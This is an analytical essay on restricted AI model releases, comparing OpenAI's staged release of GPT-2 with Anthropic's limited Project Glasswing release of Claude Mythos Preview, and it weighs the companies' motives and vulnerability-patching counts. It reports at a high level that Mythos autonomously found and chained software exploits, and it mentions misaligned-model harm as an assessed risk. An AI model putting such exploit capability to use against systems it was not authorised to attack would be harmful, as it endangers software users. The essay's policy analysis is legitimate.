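OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing the model but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and most of the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably created some of the interest it was worried about. They also knew that several governments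 had experimented with language models, and that watching public forums would not reveal what states or organised criminals were doing.

### Copies by students and other laboratories

The first close substitute for GPT-2 came from researchers who thought OpenAI was withholding too much. In late May, after about two months of work, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a family of similar models that specialised in fake news. The team published the smaller versions and the training code, and sent the largest version to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that vetting an applicant meant looking up their name on Google.

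In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The project had taken about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy describes solving undocumented problems with Google's chips by trial and error. The first chips had too little memory, and he had almost given up when Google's staff offered him a much larger system.

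Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy and explained the risk of disinformation in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that a custom of waiting would matter a great deal once AI systems became dangerous. That persuaded Leahy to keep his model private. The model later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, though he wrote in *Addendum* that this did not affect his main arguments.

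Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had released the 774-million version. Their copy generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions on standard tests. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two master's students who had never worked on language models could do this, an overwhelming number of other people could too.

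Sagar, in *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, put the cost of recreating the model at $50,000 of free computing from Google, while Shevlane gives $500,000. The students trained ten models, and the first was the best, so the figures are compatible if the smaller one is the price of a single attempt. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could recreate the model for under $10,000.

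In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories.

### How much delay one company can impose

OpenAI held back the full model for almost nine months, but anyone could download the Brown copy for the last eleven weeks of that period. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months for a comparable model. Commey's illustrative baseline, an average of just over a year for a sophisticated adversary, would have overestimated the wait in this case.

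The delay was short because computing was the only real obstacle. OpenAI had described its method in the paper, and the training text came from public web pages. Google then removed much of that obstacle by giving away computing. According to Gokaslan, it wanted researchers to publish papers on large models that were easy to train only on its own chips. It asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid press reports that it was handing out dangerous computing power. A company that sells chips or computing can have a commercial reason to shorten another company's delay.

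The delay would have been even shorter if other groups had not cooperated. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a full-sized model. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, trained its own version and chose not to release a larger one before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights, a decision the senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

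Shevlane argues that companies found it easier than universities did to hold back research, because a company can review papers before publication and order staff not to publish them, while a university has little such power over its students. Once a student with a donated computer can copy the model, a company that wants a long delay has to persuade a very large number of people, and one refusal is enough to end the delay.

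The delay hardly affected states or rich criminal groups, which could have paid for a copy at any time. Solaiman and colleagues accepted this and expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

### Publicity, closed science and exaggerated danger

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised a largely negative response from academics who study language processing. Many of them said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

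The charge of publicity-seeking had some basis. OpenAI had briefed journalists before it told other scientists, and during 2019 it was moving away from its non-profit structure and raising money. Shevlane points out that even a sincere company must justify holding a model back by saying that the model can do something new, which competitors will hear as a claim to a breakthrough.

People also disagreed about what counted as new. One researcher mocked OpenAI because GPT-2 had only slightly beaten the previous record on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text (17.5 against 18.3, where lower is better). That was a fair point about scientific progress, but OpenAI's staff were reacting to the text GPT-2 produced, and text can become much more convincing to readers even when the test score improves only slightly.

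The complaint about closed science was stronger. Apart from the four partners, researchers had the same access as the public, and Zellers argued that they could not build defences against models they could not study. OpenAI had offered his group a restricted demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. The group built Grover instead, and the Brown students began their copy after failing to get access. OpenAI's restrictions on researchers had encouraged them to build the substitutes that shortened its delay.

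*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes letting a neutral board decide who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access to the model if they published something unflattering.

### Practice for higher stakes

OpenAI responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that GPT-2's release was partly a rehearsal. The senior employee told Shevlane in 2020 that withholding the model had been important because of possible misuse and also as "a symbolic thing". The employee argued that AI was advancing quickly, so the field should start changing its publishing habits "when it will seem like a big joke", or it would not be ready when those habits mattered. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers had named writing realistic long articles as an exciting use for a similar model.

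OpenAI's February announcement already called the decision an experiment that might serve as a case study, so the rehearsal was not an excuse invented once GPT-2 had proved harmless. By November, the rehearsal had become the main reason for continuing the staged release. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. It did not claim that the delay prevented much harm in those last weeks.

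Rehearsing a staged release on a weak model makes sense if habits take years to form and early mistakes do little harm. But repeated false alarms make people less likely to believe a real one. One researcher compared overstating AI's abilities to running up credit card debt with the public's trust.

OpenAI did not release its first commercial product until June 2020, so holding GPT-2 back in 2019 cost it no revenue. The episode showed that a laboratory would delay a research release and accept some ridicule for it, but it is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a product that it needed to sell.

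The GPT-2 release changed what companies did, though not in the way OpenAI had planned. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, staged release never caught on, and the industry settled on testing models and adding safeguards before releasing them. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that putting models behind an API, as it did with GPT-3, followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, so it took longer for others to replicate. Outside researchers could study it through the API without receiving a file that might leak, so OpenAI could help them with less risk of the model spreading.

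### The argument from harmlessness

When OpenAI decided in February 2019 to release GPT-2 in stages, nobody had measured how many readers would believe its articles or how well software could detect them. People often call OpenAI's caution hype because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but this judges the decision by what people learned later. A precaution against a one-in-ten danger can be sensible even though it will look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

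But critics could have made part of their case without hindsight. OpenAI knew in February that others could reproduce the model and that its text was unreliable. Solaiman later wrote that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so a critic could have said in February that the delay might be too short to learn much. In April, a member of OpenAI's policy staff warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

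The evidence that GPT-2 did no harm is also weaker than people assume. It came largely from public forums, where amateurs would probably have left traces of misuse but competent spammers had no reason to discuss their work.

The best evidence that the delay prevented little harm comes from the period after it had failed, when a lack of misuse could no longer be credited to OpenAI's caution. From 22 August anyone could download a model nearly as good as the full GPT-2, and by 5 November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. If free access did not lead to visible misuse in those eleven weeks, free access in February probably would not have done much damage either. This evidence is only moderately strong, because eleven weeks is a short test and building a spam operation takes time.

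The delay might still have helped by giving people time to become more sceptical, which was one of OpenAI's aims. Nobody measured whether they did, and Kreps and McCain's second survey, which they wrote up in October, is not encouraging. Many of the 600 respondents complained that the story made no sense and some suspected fake news, but none suggested in their comments that a machine had written it.

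So the delay probably had a small effect, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere. GPT-2's record also can't show that later models are safe to release. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

GPT-2 came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison was hard to avoid because Clark and Dario Amodei, who both signed the GPT-2 announcement, had helped found Anthropic. The Decoder recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and that the industry had rolled its eyes. OpenAI was less certain than that phrase suggests. In its announcement, it cited "concerns" and admitted doubt about the decision.

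Sceptics see GPT-2 as evidence that a company can attract attention by declaring its own model dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that this is "a great way to build buzz around a new model", but expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. The Decoder also thought Anthropic had a stronger case than OpenAI, because Anthropic could point to thousands of software flaws that its model had found, while OpenAI mostly had text samples and a list of concerns.

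The Decoder also cited Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought in 2019 that staging the release of GPT-2 had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent for later projects. Ease of replication is a better test of a new restriction than the charge of hype, because outsiders can investigate how soon someone else could build an equivalent model.

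## Claude Mythos Preview: the reasons given and the motives suspected

Unlike OpenAI, which had nothing to sell when it held back GPT-2, Anthropic was already a large business when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, according to The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic's decision is therefore a better test of whether a company will give up money for safety, but it could also more easily have had commercial motives.

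### The decision of 7 April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and risks, describes a 24-hour review beforehand to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. It was Anthropic's first such review. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outsiders learned of the model in March through a data leak, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

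In its official announcement on 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

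Anthropic did not plan to release this model generally. It wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. In the meantime, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing on these terms:

- Eleven outside companies and foundations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Other organisations that maintain important software brought the total to roughly 50, by the count in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
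- Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.
- Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to groups that support or secure open-source software.
- Once the credits ended, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced.
- Anthropic would report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed, as far as it could disclose them.

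In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had withheld the model "largely" because of its hacking skills. That wording allows for other reasons, and critics have proposed several.

### Publicity and investment

As with GPT-2, some critics thought Anthropic was advertising Mythos by calling it dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told the BBC that there were "a lot of cracks" in the story that Mythos was too powerful to release. In the Observer, she objected that the company had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports flaws that don't exist. That rate matters because a tool that produces thousands of reports may be a burden if most of them are wrong.

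The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also complained that talk of future danger distracts people from present harms, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Restricting access may also make a product more attractive. *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, from the public relations trade publication PRmoment, describes how Anthropic could appear both technically advanced and responsible by presenting Mythos as powerful but tightly controlled. Both qualities appeal to business customers and investors. Within weeks, Anthropic was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion and aiming to go public as early as October, according to The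 Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026).

Anthropic had given outsiders some ways to check its claims. The software's maintainers had already patched the three flaws it named. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document it has not yet released. Once it releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the document has not changed since April. Anthropic had also let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model. None of this supplies the false-positive rate that Khlaaf asked for, but a company that only wanted attention would have been taking a risk by making claims that others could later disprove.

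Critics also disagree about what the publicity was for. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argue that AI executives help keep regulators away by calling their own products dangerous. This argument doesn't fit what happened with Mythos. PRmoment reports that the European Union entered talks with Anthropic about the model, and Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes the White House starting to shape who could use the most advanced systems. If Anthropic hoped its warnings would keep officials away, it badly misjudged how they would respond. It may instead have hoped to influence the rules, a motive that is harder to dismiss.

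The publicity explanation also has to account for the restriction itself, since Anthropic could have announced a remarkable model and sold it the same day. Restricting the model may have drawn more attention, but it delayed revenue that investors would have liked to see. Anthropic made a version public in June, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares. A sceptic could suppose that the company wanted attention in April and sales in June, but an explanation that fits both withholding the model and releasing it gains little support from either. The evidence shows that Anthropic benefited from the attention, but not that it would have released the model in April if there had been no attention to gain.

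### A shortage of computing capacity

The best evidence for a commercial explanation comes from Anthropic. In an unpublished blog post that it accidentally made public, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to run. According to The Information, Anthropic wrote that it would have to make the model much more efficient before any general release. So Anthropic had a reason to delay general release that was unrelated to hackers.

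Anthropic's existing products were already short of capacity. The Information found that Claude had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026) reported that some people had suspected from the start that Anthropic could not handle the additional demand. Their accusation grew louder as outside analysts questioned how large an advance Mythos was.

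Amodei described the mismatch in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic had planned for its computing capacity to grow tenfold in a year, or about 1.8-fold per quarter, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. If revenue tracked the use of computing, and supply matched demand in January, customers would have wanted about 70% more computing by the end of March than Anthropic had planned to have. Amodei thought the company could close such gaps by buying more computing, though this "might just take a month or two". That delay is close to the time between the April announcement and the June release.

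The Wall Street Journal reported that the US government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because Anthropic lacked the computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson denied the shortage, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint". Anthropic then added about 150 organisations on 2 June, which supports the denial. But the spokesperson was answering a report about adding selected companies. Anthropic could have had enough chips for another 150 organisations and still too few to offer Mythos to everyone who pays for Claude.

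A shortage of chips can't explain all the terms, however. A company short of chips can raise its price, set quotas or start a waiting list, and has no reason to care what its customers do with the answers. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software, and let them use the model only for security. It also gave away computing it could have sold, though fifty organisations would not have used much of its capacity.

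The June release doesn't settle the matter either. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that large new computing deals made general release possible. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Fortune that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Both accounts may be true, because Anthropic was buying computing capacity and building safeguards at the same time.

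According to Lee, Anthropic says safety was its only motive. That is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft. More likely, the cost of running Mythos would have delayed a full general release even if the model had been harmless, and the hacking risk determined who got access in the meantime and for what purpose.

### Protection against copying, and a premium market

In the week of the announcement, TechCrunch's *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet* asked whether Anthropic was really protecting itself. AIChief's *Anthropics Mythos is its limited release for public good or self interest* describes two ways it might have been doing so. The first is by guarding against distillation, which threatens a company that has spent heavily on training because a competitor can copy its model and get much of the benefit without the expense. Anthropic had publicly accused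 Chinese firms of trying to copy its models, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were working together to identify and block such attempts.

Gating a model makes it harder to copy through distillation, since the developer knows every customer. Preventing copies protects the developer's business, but in this case it also helps to keep Mythos's hacking skills from criminals, because anyone who reproduced those skills in another model could remove the safeguards or publish the weights. A company that cared only about profit and one that cared only about safety would both try to stop distillation.

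The list of partners makes it less likely that Anthropic restricted the model mainly to prevent copying. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia were among the first organisations to get it, and all four belong to corporate groups that develop their own AI models. Anthropic may have trusted them, but not Chinese firms, to keep to a contract. Even so, fear of Chinese copying would not explain why it turned away its many ordinary business customers. Anthropic was still concerned about copying when it made a version of the model public in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company diverted requests connected with distillation, and risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, to a weaker model.

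AIChief also suggests that selective release lets an AI company offer large businesses something that ordinary customers can't buy. The price partners pay once their credits run out fits this, as does the presence of some of the world's richest companies among them, but the ban on uses other than security does not. Mythos was also much better than earlier models at general programming and office work, for which businesses pay a great deal. A company building a premium market would have sold the model for those purposes, but Anthropic's terms limited each partner to a fraction of what it might have bought.

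Anthropic still gives some customers more access than others. In October it announced three levels of vetted access for security professionals, who get its best models with fewer filters. A company might create such levels to charge more or to keep dangerous functions from people it hasn't vetted, so their existence doesn't establish the motive.

### A restriction that Anthropic's policy did not require

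Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold Mythos back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

One reason is that hacking was not among the dangers on which the policy assessment focused. Anthropic assessed four:

- help with making known chemical or biological weapons;
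- help with inventing new ones;
- harm from a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions;
- AI that dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI.

Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all of these areas. For new weapons, it wrote that this would hold even if it made Mythos generally available. It covered the model's hacking skills in a separate chapter.

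Anthropic announced a threat to economies and national security on the same day as it called catastrophic risk low. These statements can seem contradictory partly because its policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. To comply with regulations, Anthropic also uses a much lower standard, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A large cyberattack could meet the regulatory standard and still fall far short of the policy's.

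Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions set capability thresholds and linked them to "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections, and Anthropic had to determine which level a model needed. Under version 3, Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but published judgements of overall risk now carry more weight. It must regularly publish Risk Reports on its models. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. A company officer makes the final determination.

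These are mainly duties to assess risks and explain the results. Outsiders can criticise how Anthropic carries them out, and some have. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed its own deadline. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, but wrote in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether Anthropic broke the rule depends on whether giving the model to those partners counted as deploying it.

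Some people conclude from the footnote that the policy failed, because it would have let Anthropic sell everyone a model that the company itself thought too dangerous to sell. Others conclude that the policy was built for extreme risks and that the company dealt with a less extreme one by other means. On either reading, no rule required the restriction, which makes it look like editorial control. Anthropic had not committed in advance to withholding a model with these skills, so it broke no commitment by ending the restriction. It had said in April that it needed better safeguards first, but it had not said how good they had to be, and nobody outside the company could make it set a standard.

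In June, the technology writer Om Malik (2026) complained that Anthropic had named the model, controlled who could use it, and decided "what story gets told about it". He compared Amodei to the emperor Augustus, who encouraged a myth that made his power seem inevitable. The comparison is unkind, but Malik is right about Anthropic's control.

### Why a discretionary decision can be responsible

A company writes its safety rules before it knows what its next model will be able to do. If the model turns out to have a dangerous skill that the rules do not cover, the company can release it, as the rules permit, or hold it back and explain why. Few people would call releasing it the more responsible choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, was facing a definite threat, because letting anyone with a credit card use the model would give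 attackers new ways to break into nearly all the software on Earth.

Holding a model back is also easier to reverse than releasing it. Anthropic could make Mythos available a month later if its fears proved exaggerated, but it could not undo break-ins that had already happened. When a danger is new and uncertain, this difference favours a temporary restriction, even if no rule requires one.

A rule would not have removed all discretion either. Anthropic writes its own policy and can change it, as it did in February and again, in a smaller way, in April. A written rule makes a reversal more visible, since outsiders can compare the old and new texts, but does not prevent it. In a comment on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested interpreting any unenforceable promise from an AI company to mean that the company now thinks it will want to keep the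 promise later, "unless it's hard or costly".

A company with the discretion to withhold a dangerous model can also choose to release the next one. Anthropic could reduce this problem by turning its April judgement into a rule that it will not release a model above a stated level of hacking skill until the safeguards pass a set test. It could still use its judgement on unforeseen dangers, but the rule would apply whenever the same kind of danger recurred.

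### Judging a motive from outside

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe why its executives restricted the model's release, and even the executives may not know how much each reason counted. But outsiders can ask what each motive would have led the company to do.

| Suspected main motive | What it predicts while access is limited | What it predicts about the end of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Limits on what approved users may do, and money for defenders who are not customers | It ends when safeguards pass tests |
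| Publicity | Dramatic claims and few details that outsiders can check | It ends when scarcity stops attracting attention |
| Shortage of computing | High prices or quotas, with any paying use allowed | It ends when chips arrive or the model gets cheaper to run |
| Fear of copying | Exclusion of suspected copiers, with other customers admitted | It ends when the company can detect copying |
| Premium sales | Sales to large companies for every purpose | It lasts until a competitor offers something as good |

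The ban on other uses and the donations to open-source groups fit a motive of preventing misuse better than they fit the alternatives. The timing of the release is weaker evidence of the motive. By June, Anthropic had filters against both hacking and copying and had signed new deals for computing power, so several motives would have led it to release the model at about the same time. The timing would have been more informative if Anthropic had published conditions for ending the restriction, of the kind Commey suggests.

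A decision's cost to the company is also evidence of its motive. In October 2026 Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by publishing a list of nine decisions that he believed had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. He had already told Bloomberg in June that withholding it had hurt the business.

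Anthropic probably did sacrifice something by restricting the model, but less than "four months" suggests. The public release on 9 June came 15 weeks after the first internal use on 24 February. Six of those weeks came before the April announcement, and Anthropic would have needed some of them to test and prepare any model. The restriction also applied only to customers, so Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout, and Amodei told Bloomberg that Claude was helping the company develop its models faster. Anthropic therefore gave up part of its lead in products but kept whatever advantage the model gave its researchers.

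A shortage of computing power would reduce the cost further. If all of Anthropic's chips were busy serving paying customers, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else, so the company would have lost only the difference between what the chips could earn from Mythos and what they were already earning. The two main disputes about Mythos are therefore connected, because the more a shortage explains the restriction, the weaker the sacrifice is as evidence of concern for safety.

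The money Anthropic committed to Glasswing is not strong evidence either. At the company's sales rate in early 2026, $100 million was about two days' revenue, and $4 million was about two hours'. Anthropic's prices were probably above the cost of running the model, so the credits would have cost it less than their face value.

A better clue might come from how Anthropic behaves when safety conflicts with its own interests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described Calvin's response to this in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). He listed what Anthropic had done over the previous year: made a $500 billion computing deal, set up a team to design its own chips, let Claude take on 26% of its research and development, and changed its safety commitments. Calvin thought that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have called them proof that OpenAI put profit before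 humanity.

That is a good test of whether people apply the same standard to both companies, but it is weaker evidence of why Anthropic restricted Mythos. A company might sincerely hold back a dangerous product and still compete hard in everything else. Amodei's defence was that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if its models are among the best, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". But by that reasoning, almost any competitive decision, such as buying more chips or releasing a better model, could count as a contribution to safety. Evidence that Anthropic competes hard therefore can't refute or support his account, and only decisions that weaken Anthropic's position can.

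In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic cutting off access to its models in China, which cost the company several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue. Relative to Anthropic's size at the time, this was a larger sacrifice than the Glasswing credits. But cutting off Chinese customers also made the models harder to copy, so even this example involves mixed motives.

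Critics need to apply the same discipline to their own explanations. When Anthropic changed its safety policy, Khlaaf called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The institute's press list shows that the Guardian quoted her in almost the same words about Mythos in April. The Guardian may have reused the earlier remark. But if she meant it about both decisions, she is giving the same explanation for Anthropic weakening its safety commitments and for Anthropic withholding its best model. She would then have to say what Anthropic could have done that would not indicate commercial motives.

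### Mixed motives and later decisions

Anthropic most likely restricted Mythos because it was worried about hacking and could not cheaply serve everyone, and it probably did not mind the attention. Whether the restriction reduced harm does not depend on these motives, because they made no difference to what a criminal without access to Mythos could do.

If the shortage meant Anthropic could not have served everyone in April, the alternative to Glasswing was probably a small, expensive general release with quotas. Such a release might still have been dangerous, because an attacker needs only one account, and a single serious flaw can be worth far more than the price of finding it. By choosing its users instead of selling to the highest bidders, Anthropic probably changed who got the model more than how many people got it.

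Anthropic's motive is more useful for predicting what it will do next. It will hold back a smaller model that is just as good at hacking but cheap to run if it delayed Mythos mainly because of the danger, but not if the main reason was the cost of running Mythos. The clearest test would be whether Anthropic holds back a dangerous model that it could afford to sell to everyone on the day it finished testing.

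## Claude Mythos Preview: what the restriction achieved

Project Glasswing led to thousands of reports of software flaws. Those reports came from giving Mythos to defenders, which Anthropic could have done while selling the model to everyone else. The effect of the restriction itself depends on which flaws defenders fixed before attackers could get an equally good model.

### Repairs by organisations with early access

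Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the clearest account of how a defender used the model. On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

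Mozilla had already searched Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model on general sale. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Mythos found twelve times as many flaws as Opus, but the comparison was not controlled, and a longer search may explain part of the difference.

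Mozilla had Mythos before the announcement, so it would have found the 271 flaws whatever Anthropic decided about general release. If Anthropic had put the model on sale on 7 April, attackers would have had two weeks to find the same flaws before the fixes came out, and longer on computers whose owners were slow to update. The restriction's benefit for Firefox was modest, about two weeks, but during that time one working attack could have reached a very large number of people.

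Other organisations have published less. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so the total mostly measures the repair work they had identified.

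### Open-source flaws and the queue for repairs

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it has published counts for each stage of this work. After Mythos finds a flaw, an outside security firm usually reproduces it and judges how serious it is. Anthropic then sends a report to the program's maintainers, who write and release a fix. The flaw remains as useful to an attacker as before until users install that fix.

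Coopersmith (2026) copied the 22 May reporting and patching counts into a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the current dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
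| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes flaws that other Claude models found, so it overstates what Mythos Preview achieved.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the usual 90 days before publication had not yet passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those fixes. Many maintainers, often volunteers, were already overloaded with poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

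By November, the 90 days could no longer explain the delay in patching flaws from the early reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of that first batch after more than five months. The real share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports. Part of the gap is harmless, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of the reports in that batch without checking them first, and some of those were presumably false alarms.

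Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that had been patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported, so it leaves out the slow cases. Using it as the defenders' speed in the formula for a defender-first window would give a much too optimistic answer.

If maintainers worked at a steady pace between the two dates in the table, they had made only a quarter of these repairs, about 155, by 9 June, when Anthropic began selling a Mythos-level model to the public. Anthropic put filters on that model to block hacking requests, so the protected period may have continued after that date, but for most of these flaws it then depended on the filters instead of the restriction.

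Anthropic also had a backlog of flaws to report. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 confirmed flaws to maintainers and blamed limited capacity. Some of the rest may duplicate known flaws, but thousands of confirmed flaws were probably still in software that people were using, without the maintainers' knowledge.

### Disputes over the counts

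In April, Khlaaf complained that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate. Anthropic supplied one in May, when reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws and found 90.6% of them real. By November, the figure had risen to 94.2%. These rates count a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

Maintainers have judged the findings less favourably. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined the public ledger about five months after the launch. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also describes the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug, and one was a real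 vulnerability.

Garrity also found that the counts disagreed. The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, while the ledger behind it listed 202. Schneier had complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Missing ledger entries are a more likely explanation than invented patches, since Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. But outsiders can't yet use the ledger to check the dashboard's total.

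In 18 cases the maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. According to an earlier review by VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. These overlaps show that other people, possibly including attackers, were finding some of the same flaws with other tools.

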